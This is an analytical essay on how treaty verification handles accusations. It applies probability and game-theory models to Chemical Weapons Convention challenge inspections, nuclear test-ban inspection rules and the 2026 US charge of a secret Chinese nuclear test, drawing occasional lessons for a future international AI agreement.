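How much an alarm should lower confidence that a state is complying depends on how common violations are. Suppose that 5% of inspected states are violating an agreement, and that a monitoring system raises an alarm for 90% of violators and 10% of compliant states. In 1,000 cases, the system would flag 45 violators and 95 compliant states, so about 32% of alarms would point to real violations.

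An alarm is nine times as likely from a violator as from a compliant state, so it multiplies the odds of a violation by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19. A second alarm from an independent source with the same error rates multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81:19, or a probability of 81%.

If both alarms trace back to one informant, the probability stays at 32%. Many real cases fall between full independence and a shared origin. If the second source repeats the first half the time and makes its own observation the other half, two alarms give a probability of 45%, much closer to the figure for one alarm than to the figure for two independent alarms. If a treaty let its members count the states supporting a charge without checking where each got its information, they could mistake support among allies for independent evidence.

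Requiring two independent alarms reduces the share of compliant states that trigger a false alarm from 10% to 1%, but it raises the share of violations missed from 10% to 19%.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that demanding too much certainty about who attacked can even weaken deterrence. In its model, a defender suffers an attack, such as a cyberattack, and gets only a noisy signal of which of several possible attackers was responsible. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. Fewer false alarms do strengthen deterrence in this model. As in the inspection game, the defender does better by committing in advance to a response, but not by promising to retaliate harder after every signal.

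The calculations so far treat an alarm as a reading from an instrument, but a charge by a government is weaker evidence if the government might have made it anyway. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the accuser is acting on a pretext and would have made the charge whatever its monitors showed. A charge would then follow 92.5% of violations, but also 32.5% of cases of compliance, and the probability that it is true would fall from 32% to 13%. Others have to discount an honest accuser's charge as much as a dishonest one's unless they can check the evidence.

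Judging several charges against one state together creates a further difficulty. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) compare two ways of judging a defendant accused of several offences. A court may convict if it thinks the defendant probably committed at least one of them, without saying which, or it may judge each accusation separately. Under the first rule, with a severe punishment, offenders choose their offences so that a witness to one has reason to think the other witnesses saw nothing. Because witnesses fear retaliation and want support, their reports become a poor guide to what they saw, and offences become frequent. Separate judgements keep the reports informative. The model concerns individual witnesses, but it gives a reason beyond fairness to judge each AI charge against a country separately.

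### Accusers with interests of their own

Most witnesses to a breach have something to fear, whether they are engineers or small states that depend on the accused for trade. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study an authority that relies on reports it cannot verify, from a monitor whom the accused can threaten. If the authority intervenes after every report and never otherwise, each intervention reveals that the monitor made a report. The accused can then threaten to retaliate after any intervention, and the monitor keeps quiet. The authority does better if it sometimes acts without a report and sometimes doesn't act on one. For example, if it intervened after 80% of reports and in 30% of cases without any, reporting would raise the monitor's risk of retaliation by 50 percentage points instead of 100.

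Random inspections of AI sites would give a source this kind of cover. They might also make accusations made as a pretext less useful, since a visit that could have been routine is harder to present as a scandal. But the authority has to leave some credible reports unanswered, which is hard to defend if one of them turns out to be correct.

Fear of retaliation or of a penalty can keep people silent. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models an employee who knows whether the firm has broken the law and can file a case against it either way. The employee receives a reward if the court convicts the firm and pays a sanction if it acquits. Filing is worthwhile when the odds of a conviction exceed the ratio of the sanction to the reward.

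If the court gets 20% of cases wrong in each direction, the odds of conviction are 4 to 1 for a guilty firm and 1 to 4 for an innocent one. Any sanction between a quarter of the reward and four times the reward will then encourage true reports and deter false ones. If the sanction is smaller, employees also accuse innocent firms, and if it is larger, nobody reports anything and every firm breaks the law. If the court gets 40% of cases wrong, the sanction has to be between two thirds of the reward and one and a half times the reward. Buccirossi and colleagues find that better accuracy is the only change with unambiguously good effects. A stricter standard of proof discourages both false and true reports, and a strict enough standard stops all reporting.

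These results apply only partly to treaties. An employee in the model knows the truth, while a government usually has to guess from incomplete evidence. The employee also gains nothing from an accusation that fails, whereas a government may get much of what it wanted as soon as it makes the accusation.

### An illustrative model of the accuser's choice

Both differences fit into a simple model. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A government believes with probability q that the treaty organisation would confirm its charge. It gains v if that happens and pays c if it doesn't. It also gains b from making the charge at all, for example from headlines, a look inside a rival's laboratory or an excuse to leave the agreement. On average, accusing is worth

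q × v + b − (1 − q) × c.

This is positive when q is greater than (c − b)/(v + c), so that fraction is the confidence the government needs before it accuses.

Suppose v and c are both 10. An honest government, which gains nothing from the accusation itself (b = 0), needs the chance of confirmation to be above 50% before it accuses. A pretextual government with b = 2 needs it to be above only 40%. If the chance is between 40% and 50%, only the pretextual government accuses.

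Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the honest accuser's threshold always exceeds the pretextual government's by b/(v + c), a gap that shrinks as the penalty grows but never closes. Punishing every unconfirmed charge therefore deters honest accusers first. A penalty still deters charges with no evidence behind them, because if c were no greater than b, the pretextual government would accuse even when it had almost no chance of success.

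The order changes only if the penalty falls mainly on pretextual accusers. Suppose a tribunal reviews each unconfirmed charge and imposes the penalty of 10 on 10% of honest accusers and 80% of pretextual ones. The average penalties are then 1 and 8, so the honest accuser needs about 9% confidence (1/11) and the pretextual one needs about 33% (6/18).

| Rule for unconfirmed charges | Confidence an honest accuser needs | Confidence a pretextual accuser needs |
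|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2 every time | 17% | Almost none |
| Penalty of 10 every time | 50% | 40% |
| Penalty of 30 every time | 75% | 70% |
| Penalty of 10 for 40% of honest and 60% of pretextual accusers | 29% | 25% |
| Penalty of 10 for 10% of honest and 80% of pretextual accusers | 9% | 33% |

The tribunal has to be much better than chance at telling pretextual accusers from honest ones. Under the fourth rule, it punishes pretextual accusers 1.5 times as often as honest ones, but honest accusers still drop out first. For pretextual accusers to drop out first, their average penalty must exceed the average penalty for honest ones, h, by more than b × (1 + h/v). If the tribunal punishes 10% of honest accusers, it has to punish at least 32% of pretextual ones to deter them more than honest ones.

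The model's most doubtful assumption is that a tribunal could do this. It would have to judge the accusing government's motives, which are still disputed in the case of Iraq. Courts that penalise abusive claims face the same problem. A tribunal might do better to examine conduct, such as whether the accuser withheld contrary evidence, but a careful government acting on a pretext could learn to avoid such conduct.

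The model also assumes that the penalty matters to the government that receives it. A great power might ignore a fine, or welcome suspension from a treaty it wanted to leave. Such a government's benefit from making the charge, b, may also be far larger than 2. At b = 8, even the last rule in the table has no effect, because the expected penalty does not exceed the benefit.

Another assumption is that q is the chance that the organisation will confirm the charge, which can be much lower than the chance that the charge is true. A government that is 95% sure of a breach, but expects inspectors to confirm only half of all real breaches, has a q of 47.5%. If every unconfirmed charge carried a penalty of 10, it would not make the charge. The accused state can exploit this by obstructing the inspection, because the accuser would be penalised for an inconclusive result even if the accused caused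 it. A rule on penalties would at least have to distinguish charges that inspectors refuted from charges they could not resolve.

Reducing b, the benefit of merely accusing, avoids these difficulties because it does not change the honest accuser's threshold. If the organisation kept charges confidential until a panel had reviewed them, and let inspectors see only what the charge required, b might fall from 2 to 0.5. With a penalty of 10 for every unconfirmed charge, the pretextual accuser would then need 47.5% confidence instead of 40%, while the honest one would still need 50%. Nobody would have to judge the accuser's motives. But confidentiality works only if the accuser respects it, and a government that mainly wanted publicity could go straight to the press.

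## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons and already combines several of these safeguards. Any of its 193 member states can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, including military bases and undeclared factories. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, so the accusing state does not carry out the inspection itself. Challenge inspections were among the issues that held up the treaty negotiations (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017, *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead*).

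### From a question to a request

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a suspicious government can begin by questioning the other government directly or through the executive council, which must pass the question on within 24 hours. The other government must reply within 10 days and explain how its reply resolves the doubt. If the answer is inadequate, the council can ask for more information and have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the accuser is still unsatisfied after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the member states.

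Governments disagree about whether a state must seek clarification before requesting a challenge inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must first exhaust every form of consultation, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The European Union disagrees, and the convention's wording supports its position. Under the convention, states "should, whenever possible" try to resolve the matter first, "without prejudice" to their right to an inspection. Negotiators chose "should" to replace the stronger "shall" in an earlier draft. Requiring accusers to seek clarification first would catch some honest mistakes, but it would also give a real violator at least 10 days to remove evidence.

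The accusing state sends its inspection request simultaneously to the council and to the Director-General, who heads the technical secretariat. The request must name the accused state and the point where inspectors will enter it, describe the size and type of the site, identify the rule that the state may have broken, and give the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and helps the accuser supply anything missing, but does not judge whether the suspicion is reasonable. Article IX requires members to "refrain from unfounded inspection requests" without defining "unfounded" or setting a standard of proof. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries noted that a "concern" is enough to request an inspection and that the accuser need not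 reveal its sources.

The accuser can withhold the exact location at first. The Director-General must give it to the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. But the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the convention points out that an accused state with a seat on the council learns of the request as soon as the accuser files it, which may be days earlier.

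### The blocking vote

The Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. This requires three quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision.

The rule counts all members, not just those who vote, so a member who abstains or stays away helps the inspection as much as one who supports it. If neither disputant sits on the council, 11 members can let the inspection proceed by withholding their votes, because the remaining 30 are too few to block it. If both disputants sit on it, neither can vote to block, so only 9 other members need to withhold their votes. The experts at Tucker's workshop added that many delegates were based in Brussels and might not reach The Hague, or get instructions from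 their governments, within 12 hours. If the council fails to meet in time, the inspection goes ahead.

The rule was a compromise. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, certain developing countries feared abuse and wanted the council to decide whether each inspection should take place, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. The outcome was much closer to the American position, so a violator can't rely on having many allies on the council to keep inspectors out. The treaty banning nuclear tests instead requires a vote to approve each inspection.

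The same rule offers little protection against a pretextual request from a government with allies. In 2002 the United States and Iran both sat on the council, along with ten US allies, including Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. If the United States had requested an inspection of Iran, any nine of those allies could have ensured that it went ahead by not voting, however weak the evidence. The vote would stop an abusive request only if almost every other government on the council recognised it as abusive and was willing to say so within half a day.

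### What the inspectors may see

The limits on inspectors after they arrive therefore protect an innocent state more than the vote does. The inspectors first negotiate with the accused government over the boundary of the site, then over access to each building. Under an arrangement known as managed access, the government can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to a random selection of buildings. But it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the charge, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

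| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The council passes on a question | 24 hours |
| The accused government answers it | 10 days |
| The council may stop a requested inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| The accused government learns the location | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| The inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after arriving in the country |
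| The inspectors enter the site | 108 hours after arriving in the country |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the accused government agrees to more |

The accused state may thus have about 120 hours (five days) between learning the location and admitting inspectors to it. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada, in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), cites experts who thought this delay acceptable because modern equipment can find traces of a chemical agent in a production vessel even after extensive cleaning. The delay would matter far more at a data centre, where an operator could delete the logs in minutes.

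Inspectors can monitor the exits while they wait, but they have no right to search personal cars. During one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors could not check them all, so they focused on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

British officials have tested managed access in trial inspections of their own government's facilities. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the 2002 workshop that inspectors could be given some form of access to even the most sensitive building, provided that the staff prepared carefully. If he is right, even an unfounded request need not expose an innocent state's secrets. But these officials worked for the government being inspected, and a state that trusted the inspectors less might disagree.

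The accuser may send an observer with the inspectors if the accused agrees. In one of the British exercises, the accusation was a pretext, and the person playing the observer had orders to collect intelligence and a list of things to find out. The hosts confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and angrily declared that the hosts were hiding essential information. A host can avoid this by refusing the observer from the start, but the final report has to record the refusal.

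### The review afterwards

The inspectors' report contains their factual findings and an assessment of how far the accused state cooperated. Every member state receives it, along with comments from both the accuser and the accused. The council then has to address whether a breach occurred, whether the request fell within the convention, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must consider whether the accuser should pay some of the cost of the inspection.

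An accuser does not become liable for this penalty merely because the inspectors found nothing, which removes one risk it would otherwise have to weigh. But the penalty is weak, because a wealthy government could easily afford it and the convention does not define abuse. The council also normally needs two thirds of its members, or 28 votes, to make a substantive decision, so a government with enough allies to start a pretextual inspection would probably have most of the allies it needed to escape the penalty.

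The accused state may not get a clear verdict either. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the council can "address" a concern about compliance but has no power to decide whether a breach occurred. Some developing countries had wanted an international body to decide this, while the United States and others wanted to leave the judgement to each state. An accuser can therefore repeat its charge even after inspectors find nothing, and no institution has the authority to declare the accused innocent.

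### The record since 1997

Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, notes in another chapter of Thakur and Haru's book that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year for challenge inspections. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that no state had requested one by July 2025. No state had requested an investigation of alleged use, the convention's other formal inquiry, either.

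There appears to be no public record of a request since then, although accusations have continued. In October 2025 the Director-General expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks and reminded the council that only states could start an investigation (the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). In March 2026 Britain accused Russia of the "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and pressed Sudan to publish the findings of its own inquiry into reported attacks (the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). The same month, France joined a formal request for clarification under Article IX, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)*. States still use the early steps of the procedure without going on to an inspection.

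After so long without a request, the secretariat would have practical trouble carrying out a challenge inspection. As of May 2025, 51 member states had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

### Why nobody has asked

The public accusations against Iran and the United States allow a rough test of the usual explanations. At a 2003 conference, the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. Iran denied this. The United States almost certainly had enough allies to defeat a vote to block an inspection, and it could easily have paid for one.

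Fear of seeming abusive explains little of this case, since the United States was willing to name Iran in front of the other members. In 2002 John Bolton, a senior American official, had also publicly rejected the idea that challenge inspections were an abuse of political power. Smaller states may worry more about appearances. India compared a challenge inspection to entering someone else's house, and several of the workshop's experts expected many countries to see a request made without private talks first as a "slap in the face".

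A more convincing explanation is that governments want to protect their intelligence sources. The workshop's experts expected that anything an accuser told the council would probably leak. Inspectors would need fairly precise information to know where to look, and sharing it could show the accused government how it had been watched. Making the accusation in a speech is less risky because the accuser can give its conclusion without the evidence. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Greengarden argues that the United States could have used thousands of videos from Syria to request an inspection there in 2018 without exposing secret sources, yet it made no request.

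Governments may also fear a request in return. Iran answered the 2003 speech by accusing the United States of violating the convention, partly through US legislation. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, which Asada points out the convention does not allow. A retaliatory request could therefore have forced the United States to choose between admitting inspectors and breaking the treaty. Greengarden expects the council to block retaliatory requests as frivolous, but that would again take 31 votes. Iran, too, would have needed only nine other members not to vote for blocking its request.

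Britain has never requested a challenge inspection either, but fear of retaliation is a less likely explanation in its case. The British government argued that challenge inspections should be held regularly to make them a better deterrent, and its trial inspections had given it confidence that it could protect its own secrets.

The low odds of finding proof would discourage a government from requesting an inspection, even if it did not fear being inspected in return. The workshop's experts thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as conclusive as filled munitions, and more likely to find a pattern of anomalies. Asada argues that the public could mistake such a result for proof of innocence. He suggests that, for the United States, leaving Iran under suspicion was less harmful than having inspectors wrongly clear it.

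This is a good reason for an honest accuser to avoid an inspection, but a dishonest one could give the same reason. Cuba's charge shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba. By Asada's reading of the treaty, Cuba could have requested an inspection of the base, and the United States would have been obliged to accept it. Cuba never did. It may have believed the charge but doubted that inspectors could prove it, or feared that the United States would request an inspection in return. It may also have preferred to keep the accusation unresolved. Any of these motives could lead a government to accuse another in public without requesting an inspection.

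### Easier routes

A state that reports a chemical attack can also get technical help without demanding entry to a rival's territory, by inviting OPCW experts to take samples on its own soil. The OPCW calls this a technical assistance visit. Britain requested one after the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, and the OPCW confirmed the British identification of the poison. The accused state cannot obstruct such a visit, but samples taken in England could not by themselves establish who had made the poison. The OPCW has also sent ad hoc missions to Syria and several other countries.

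Russia, which regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, is now seeking something similar. It hopes that OPCW experts will visit in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Like the other states, Russia has chosen a form of scrutiny that it can host, whether or not its accusations are true.

These alternatives help to explain why no state requested a challenge inspection after the OPCW began its Syrian missions in the 2010s. They do less to explain the first fifteen years, when the United States raised its concerns mainly in bilateral talks. By then disuse had begun to make the procedure harder to use, because each year without a request makes the first one look like a graver accusation. The workshop's experts wanted one or two challenge inspections a year to make the procedure seem ordinary, but in 2002 they thought it could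 already no longer be called a normal part of the treaty.

Inspections that states could request without accusing anyone might have prevented this. Britain proposed such "ad hoc" inspections in 1989, but developing countries rejected them because they were too similar to challenge inspections and would have meant more visits to their factories. South Africa again raised the idea of a purely technical inspection in 2000. Its delegates said that a challenge inspection means "I am pretty sure you are cheating", whereas a state might only want to find out what was going on. Nuclear inspectors gained a comparable power in 1997, when the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a model agreement that lets them visit additional sites to resolve an inconsistency without alleging a violation.

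### Why disuse is no test of the safeguards

No state has requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades, so there have been no votes to block one and no findings of abuse. This record doesn't show whether the safeguards work. They may have deterred every abusive request, or no government may ever have wanted to make one. The procedure may also leave the accuser so exposed, and the outcome so uncertain, that it deters honest and dishonest accusers alike.

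The public charges show that the safeguards have not kept political accusations out of the convention's meetings, where governments can make them without evidence, a vote or the risk of having to pay for an inspection. Managed access is the only safeguard that has had much practical testing, in exercises where both sides wanted the inspection to work. At least one exercise simulated the whole procedure, including the special session of the council. Such exercises can reveal gaps in the timetable, but they cannot show whether governments would vote against an ally's unjustified request, because a vote in an exercise does not put the alliance at risk.

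## On-site inspection requests under the nuclear test ban, and the 2026 charge against China

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its negotiators made inspections harder to obtain than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it. A test-ban inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the 51 council members. The negotiators also limited the evidence an accuser may use and wrote stronger penalties for abuse. No state has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. When the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in February 2026, neither government could use the treaty's inspection procedure.

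### Evidence and questions

The treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive particles and gases. In February 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs the network and is preparing for the treaty's entry into force. The treaty, reprinted in Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), entitles every member to the raw data as well as the processed results. A small state with no satellites could therefore check a great power's charge for itself. The technical secretariat analyses the data, but the treaty's protocol leaves it to the member states to judge what caused an event, as Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*.

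A request for an inspection must rest on data from this network, on "relevant technical information" from a state's own monitoring tools, or on both. This rules out a charge based only on a defector's story or a newspaper report, and even a true account from an engineer at the test site if no technical data supports it. An AI agreement that copied the rule would exclude more true reports, since a nuclear explosion shakes the ground hundreds of kilometres away and an illegal training run does not. A state must also have gathered its technical information in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. The accused state could therefore dispute how the accuser got its evidence instead of what it shows.

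The test ban treaty, like the chemical weapons treaty, encourages members to ask questions before they request an inspection but does not require it. A government questioned directly by another has 48 hours to answer. If the question goes through the council, the council has up to 24 hours to pass it on and another 24 to return the answer, so the exchange can take up to four days. The chemical weapons treaty gives the accused government 10 days to reply.

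A suspicious government can also ask the Director-General for any relevant information the secretariat holds. The Director-General tells the council about this request only if the government asks. This lets an honest government find out that it has misread a signal before it accuses anyone.

### Thirty votes

The accuser files its request with both the council and the Director-General. Within six hours the Director-General must send it to the accused state, which then has 72 hours to explain itself. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, so if the Director-General and the accused state use all their time, council members have 18 hours to consider the answer. The accuser can withdraw the request if the answer satisfies it. Otherwise the council votes, and if it approves, inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request.

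Paragraph 46 of Article IV requires "at least 30 affirmative votes" from the 51-member council to approve an inspection. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can block an inspection by withholding approval. The accuser and the accused may take part in the discussion but not vote. When both sit on the council, only 49 members can vote, and 20 of them can block the inspection even if the other 29, about three-fifths, support it.

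Suppose the United States asked to inspect a site in China while both sat on the council. The treaty reserves ten seats for North America and Western Europe and seven for Eastern Europe. Even if every eligible member from those regions voted in favour, Russia included, the request would have only 16 votes and would need 14 more from the 33 eligible members in the rest of the world. Some might be American allies, such as Japan. But many others trade heavily with China, and they could abstain to avoid offending it, without having to say that the evidence was weak.

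The vote is thus an obstacle to pretextual requests, but it would also block some genuine ones. If inspectors would confirm 80% of violations when allowed in, and the council approves 60% of genuine requests, the chance that an inspection will expose a violation is 48%. That is just short of the 50% that Avenhaus's model requires to deter cheating when the gain from cheating equals the penalty.

True charges about very small explosions would probably be the hardest to support, because the accuser might have to show secret intelligence to dozens of governments within four days, with the accused taking part in the discussion. For a large explosion, the accuser could rely on the monitoring network's own data, which any member could examine.

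### Inspectors at work

Once an inspection is under way, the test ban switches to a blocking vote. The inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, then carry on unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop them. It makes sense that the accused state's friends need 26 votes to end the inspection at this stage, because the council now has evidence from inspectors who work for neither side. The vote also gives an innocent state an early chance to have a groundless inspection called off.

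| Decision | Votes needed, out of 51 | Result if the vote falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | 30 | No inspection |
| Stop it after the progress report | 26 | The inspection continues |
| Allow drilling | 26 | No drilling |
| Extend it beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | 26 | The inspection ends after 60 days |
| Overrule inspectors who want to finish early | 34 | The inspection ends |

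The accused state may protect secrets unrelated to the charge, much as under the chemical treaty, and it does not have to accept two inspections at once. The Director-General must show it the draft report and give it 48 hours to comment, propose changes and identify information that should stay within the secretariat. The Director-General must adopt the proposed changes "wherever possible" and annex the state's comments to the report. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may have their own observations attached.

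The accused has only 48 hours to answer a report on an inspection that may have lasted 130 days, but the phrase "wherever possible" gives it some influence over the wording. The accuser has no matching right to see the draft. The council receives the accuser's assessment with the final report, so members can compare the two governments' views, but they may never learn what the accused persuaded the Director-General to change.

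### Penalties for an abusive request

As under the chemical treaty, the council reviews after each inspection whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request inspections. Under paragraph 67, the council must also consider penalties if it rejects a request "on the basis that the on-site inspection request is frivolous or abusive", or ends an inspection for the same reason. It can make the accuser pay for the secretariat's preparations, or suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to serve on the council.

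Failing to get 30 votes does not by itself expose an honest accuser to these penalties. Members may withhold approval because they find the evidence thin or because they fear the accused, and neither reason makes the request abusive. The council would have to decide separately that the request was abusive. The treaty sets no special majority for that decision, so the usual two thirds of all members, or 34 votes, would presumably apply. A government with 18 supporters on the council could therefore expect to avoid penalties.

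The penalty is less clear if the inspection is completed and finds nothing. The council can still conclude that the request was abusive, but the treaty then directs it to the general measures for non-compliance instead of the three listed penalties. Under those measures, member states can restrict the rights of a government that ignores a request to correct a situation. An accuser that won the council's approval for a pretextual request might therefore face a vaguer threat of punishment than one whose request failed.

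Losing the right to request inspections is a more fitting penalty than a financial one because it takes away what the accuser misused. But it could also lead to missed violations if the suspended state had the best instruments. Nothing in Article IV would stop that state from giving its data to an ally, which could then file the request. The ally would have to be willing to act on behalf of a government that the council had just punished.

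### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He also said China had been preparing tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons", Michigan Public reported. (Yield is the energy of an explosion, measured in equivalent tons of TNT.) American compliance reports had raised concerns about Chinese testing since 2019, but according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), DiNanno's statement was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban.

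DiNanno alleged that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock. He also claimed that China had tested on a particular day, that it had done so more than once, and that it was preparing larger tests. The evidence that the United States later made public is almost entirely about the alleged test on that day.

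The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, replied within hours. He said the network had detected no event that day "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this finding. He added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, gave details of the alleged test on 17 February. He said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. The station is about 720 km from Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In the Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026), Yeaw ruled out an earthquake and mining, where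 engineers set off a rapid series of charges. He saw "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but a single explosion.

The CTBTO said in a second statement the same day that its network had detected two very small seismic events at the time in question, 12 seconds apart and "far below" the 500-tonne level. Floyd said nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

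### What independent analysts found

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake usually happens when rock slips sideways along a fault, which produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found strong compressional waves in the Makanchi signal, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when the evidence comes mainly from one station. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) maps earthquakes recorded in the area in the 1990s alongside the sites of China's last ten declared tests.

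The location of the events is also uncertain. Osugi notes that the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 km from the test site. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, puts the epicentre beneath the site. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but leans towards the American view, partly because there were two signals. It suggests that the first came from a device exploding in a cavern and the second from the cavern collapsing 12 seconds later.

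A collapse would have happened in the same place as the explosion, but the two sets of coordinates are almost 60 km apart. Locations for events this small can be badly wrong, so the coordinates neither support nor disprove the collapse theory.

The estimated size of the events depends on whether one assumes decoupling. NORSAR's estimate was between 3 and 15 tonnes of TNT, according to Osugi, and SWP reports an American estimate of 10 tonnes. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so SWP calculates that a decoupled explosion would have had a true yield of 200 to 400 tonnes. That is more than the conventional explosives in a permitted weapons experiment would release, and SWP takes this as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear. But the calculation assumes that there was a decoupled explosion. Without decoupling, the same signal came from something equivalent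 to about 10 tonnes, which could have been a chemical explosion or a small earthquake.

Satellite images did little to settle whether the test took place. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnels from March 2020 with images taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They note that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in those tunnels without leaving any sign on the surface.

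Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest several reasons why China might have tested. One is an accident, in which an experiment meant to check that a warhead was safe may have released more energy than its designers expected. They add that the treaty has no agreed definition of a nuclear test. The United States holds that the treaty bans any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood it this way. If Rodgers and Bermudez are right that there is no agreed definition, the United States and China could agree on what happened in a tunnel and still disagree about whether it breached the treaty.

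The public evidence may be only a small part of what the United States has. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, written by a former holder of DiNanno's post, says that the assessment obviously draws on intelligence the government has not released. This is plausible because the seismic record alone hardly justifies the certainty of the American statements. But other governments cannot weigh evidence they have not seen. As of 17 February, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

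### How both sides used the monitors' statements

In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation* (2026), Li Song, the country's ambassador in Vienna, said the CTBTO's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the charge was groundless. But if the network cannot reliably detect explosions below 500 tonnes, its failure to identify one is weak evidence that no smaller explosion took place. The United States was also alleging that the test was hidden by a technique that would have made it look even smaller.

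Yeaw used the same statement to criticise the CTBTO. He said the organisation had claimed a few months earlier that it could detect any test anywhere, and had admitted the limits of its network only after DiNanno's speech.

Floyd's two statements can both be true, but Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO first reported no sign of a test and mentioned the two events only 11 days later. A reader of the first statement could easily conclude that the network had ruled out a test. If Floyd had said on 6 February that there were two faint signals of unknown cause, Li would have found it harder to cite the CTBTO in China's defence, and Yeaw would have had less reason to accuse the organisation of changing its position.

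The shared monitoring network did help others check the American claim. Because the Makanchi station belongs to it, NORSAR and others could examine the signal within days. They disagreed with Washington about how much it proved, but nobody had to rely on the American government to know that something had happened at 9:18.

### Why nobody could request an inspection

The test ban enters into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it. By 2026, 178 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed the treaty without ratifying it. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Until all nine ratify, there is no executive council to receive an inspection request, and no state has a duty to answer questions within 48 hours or let inspectors in.

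The United States and China were therefore both among the states keeping the inspection procedure out of use. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify a ban in China and Russia. SWP argues that the general law of treaties still bars countries that have signed the test ban from undermining its purpose. This obligation gave the United States a legal basis for its accusation but no way to have it investigated.

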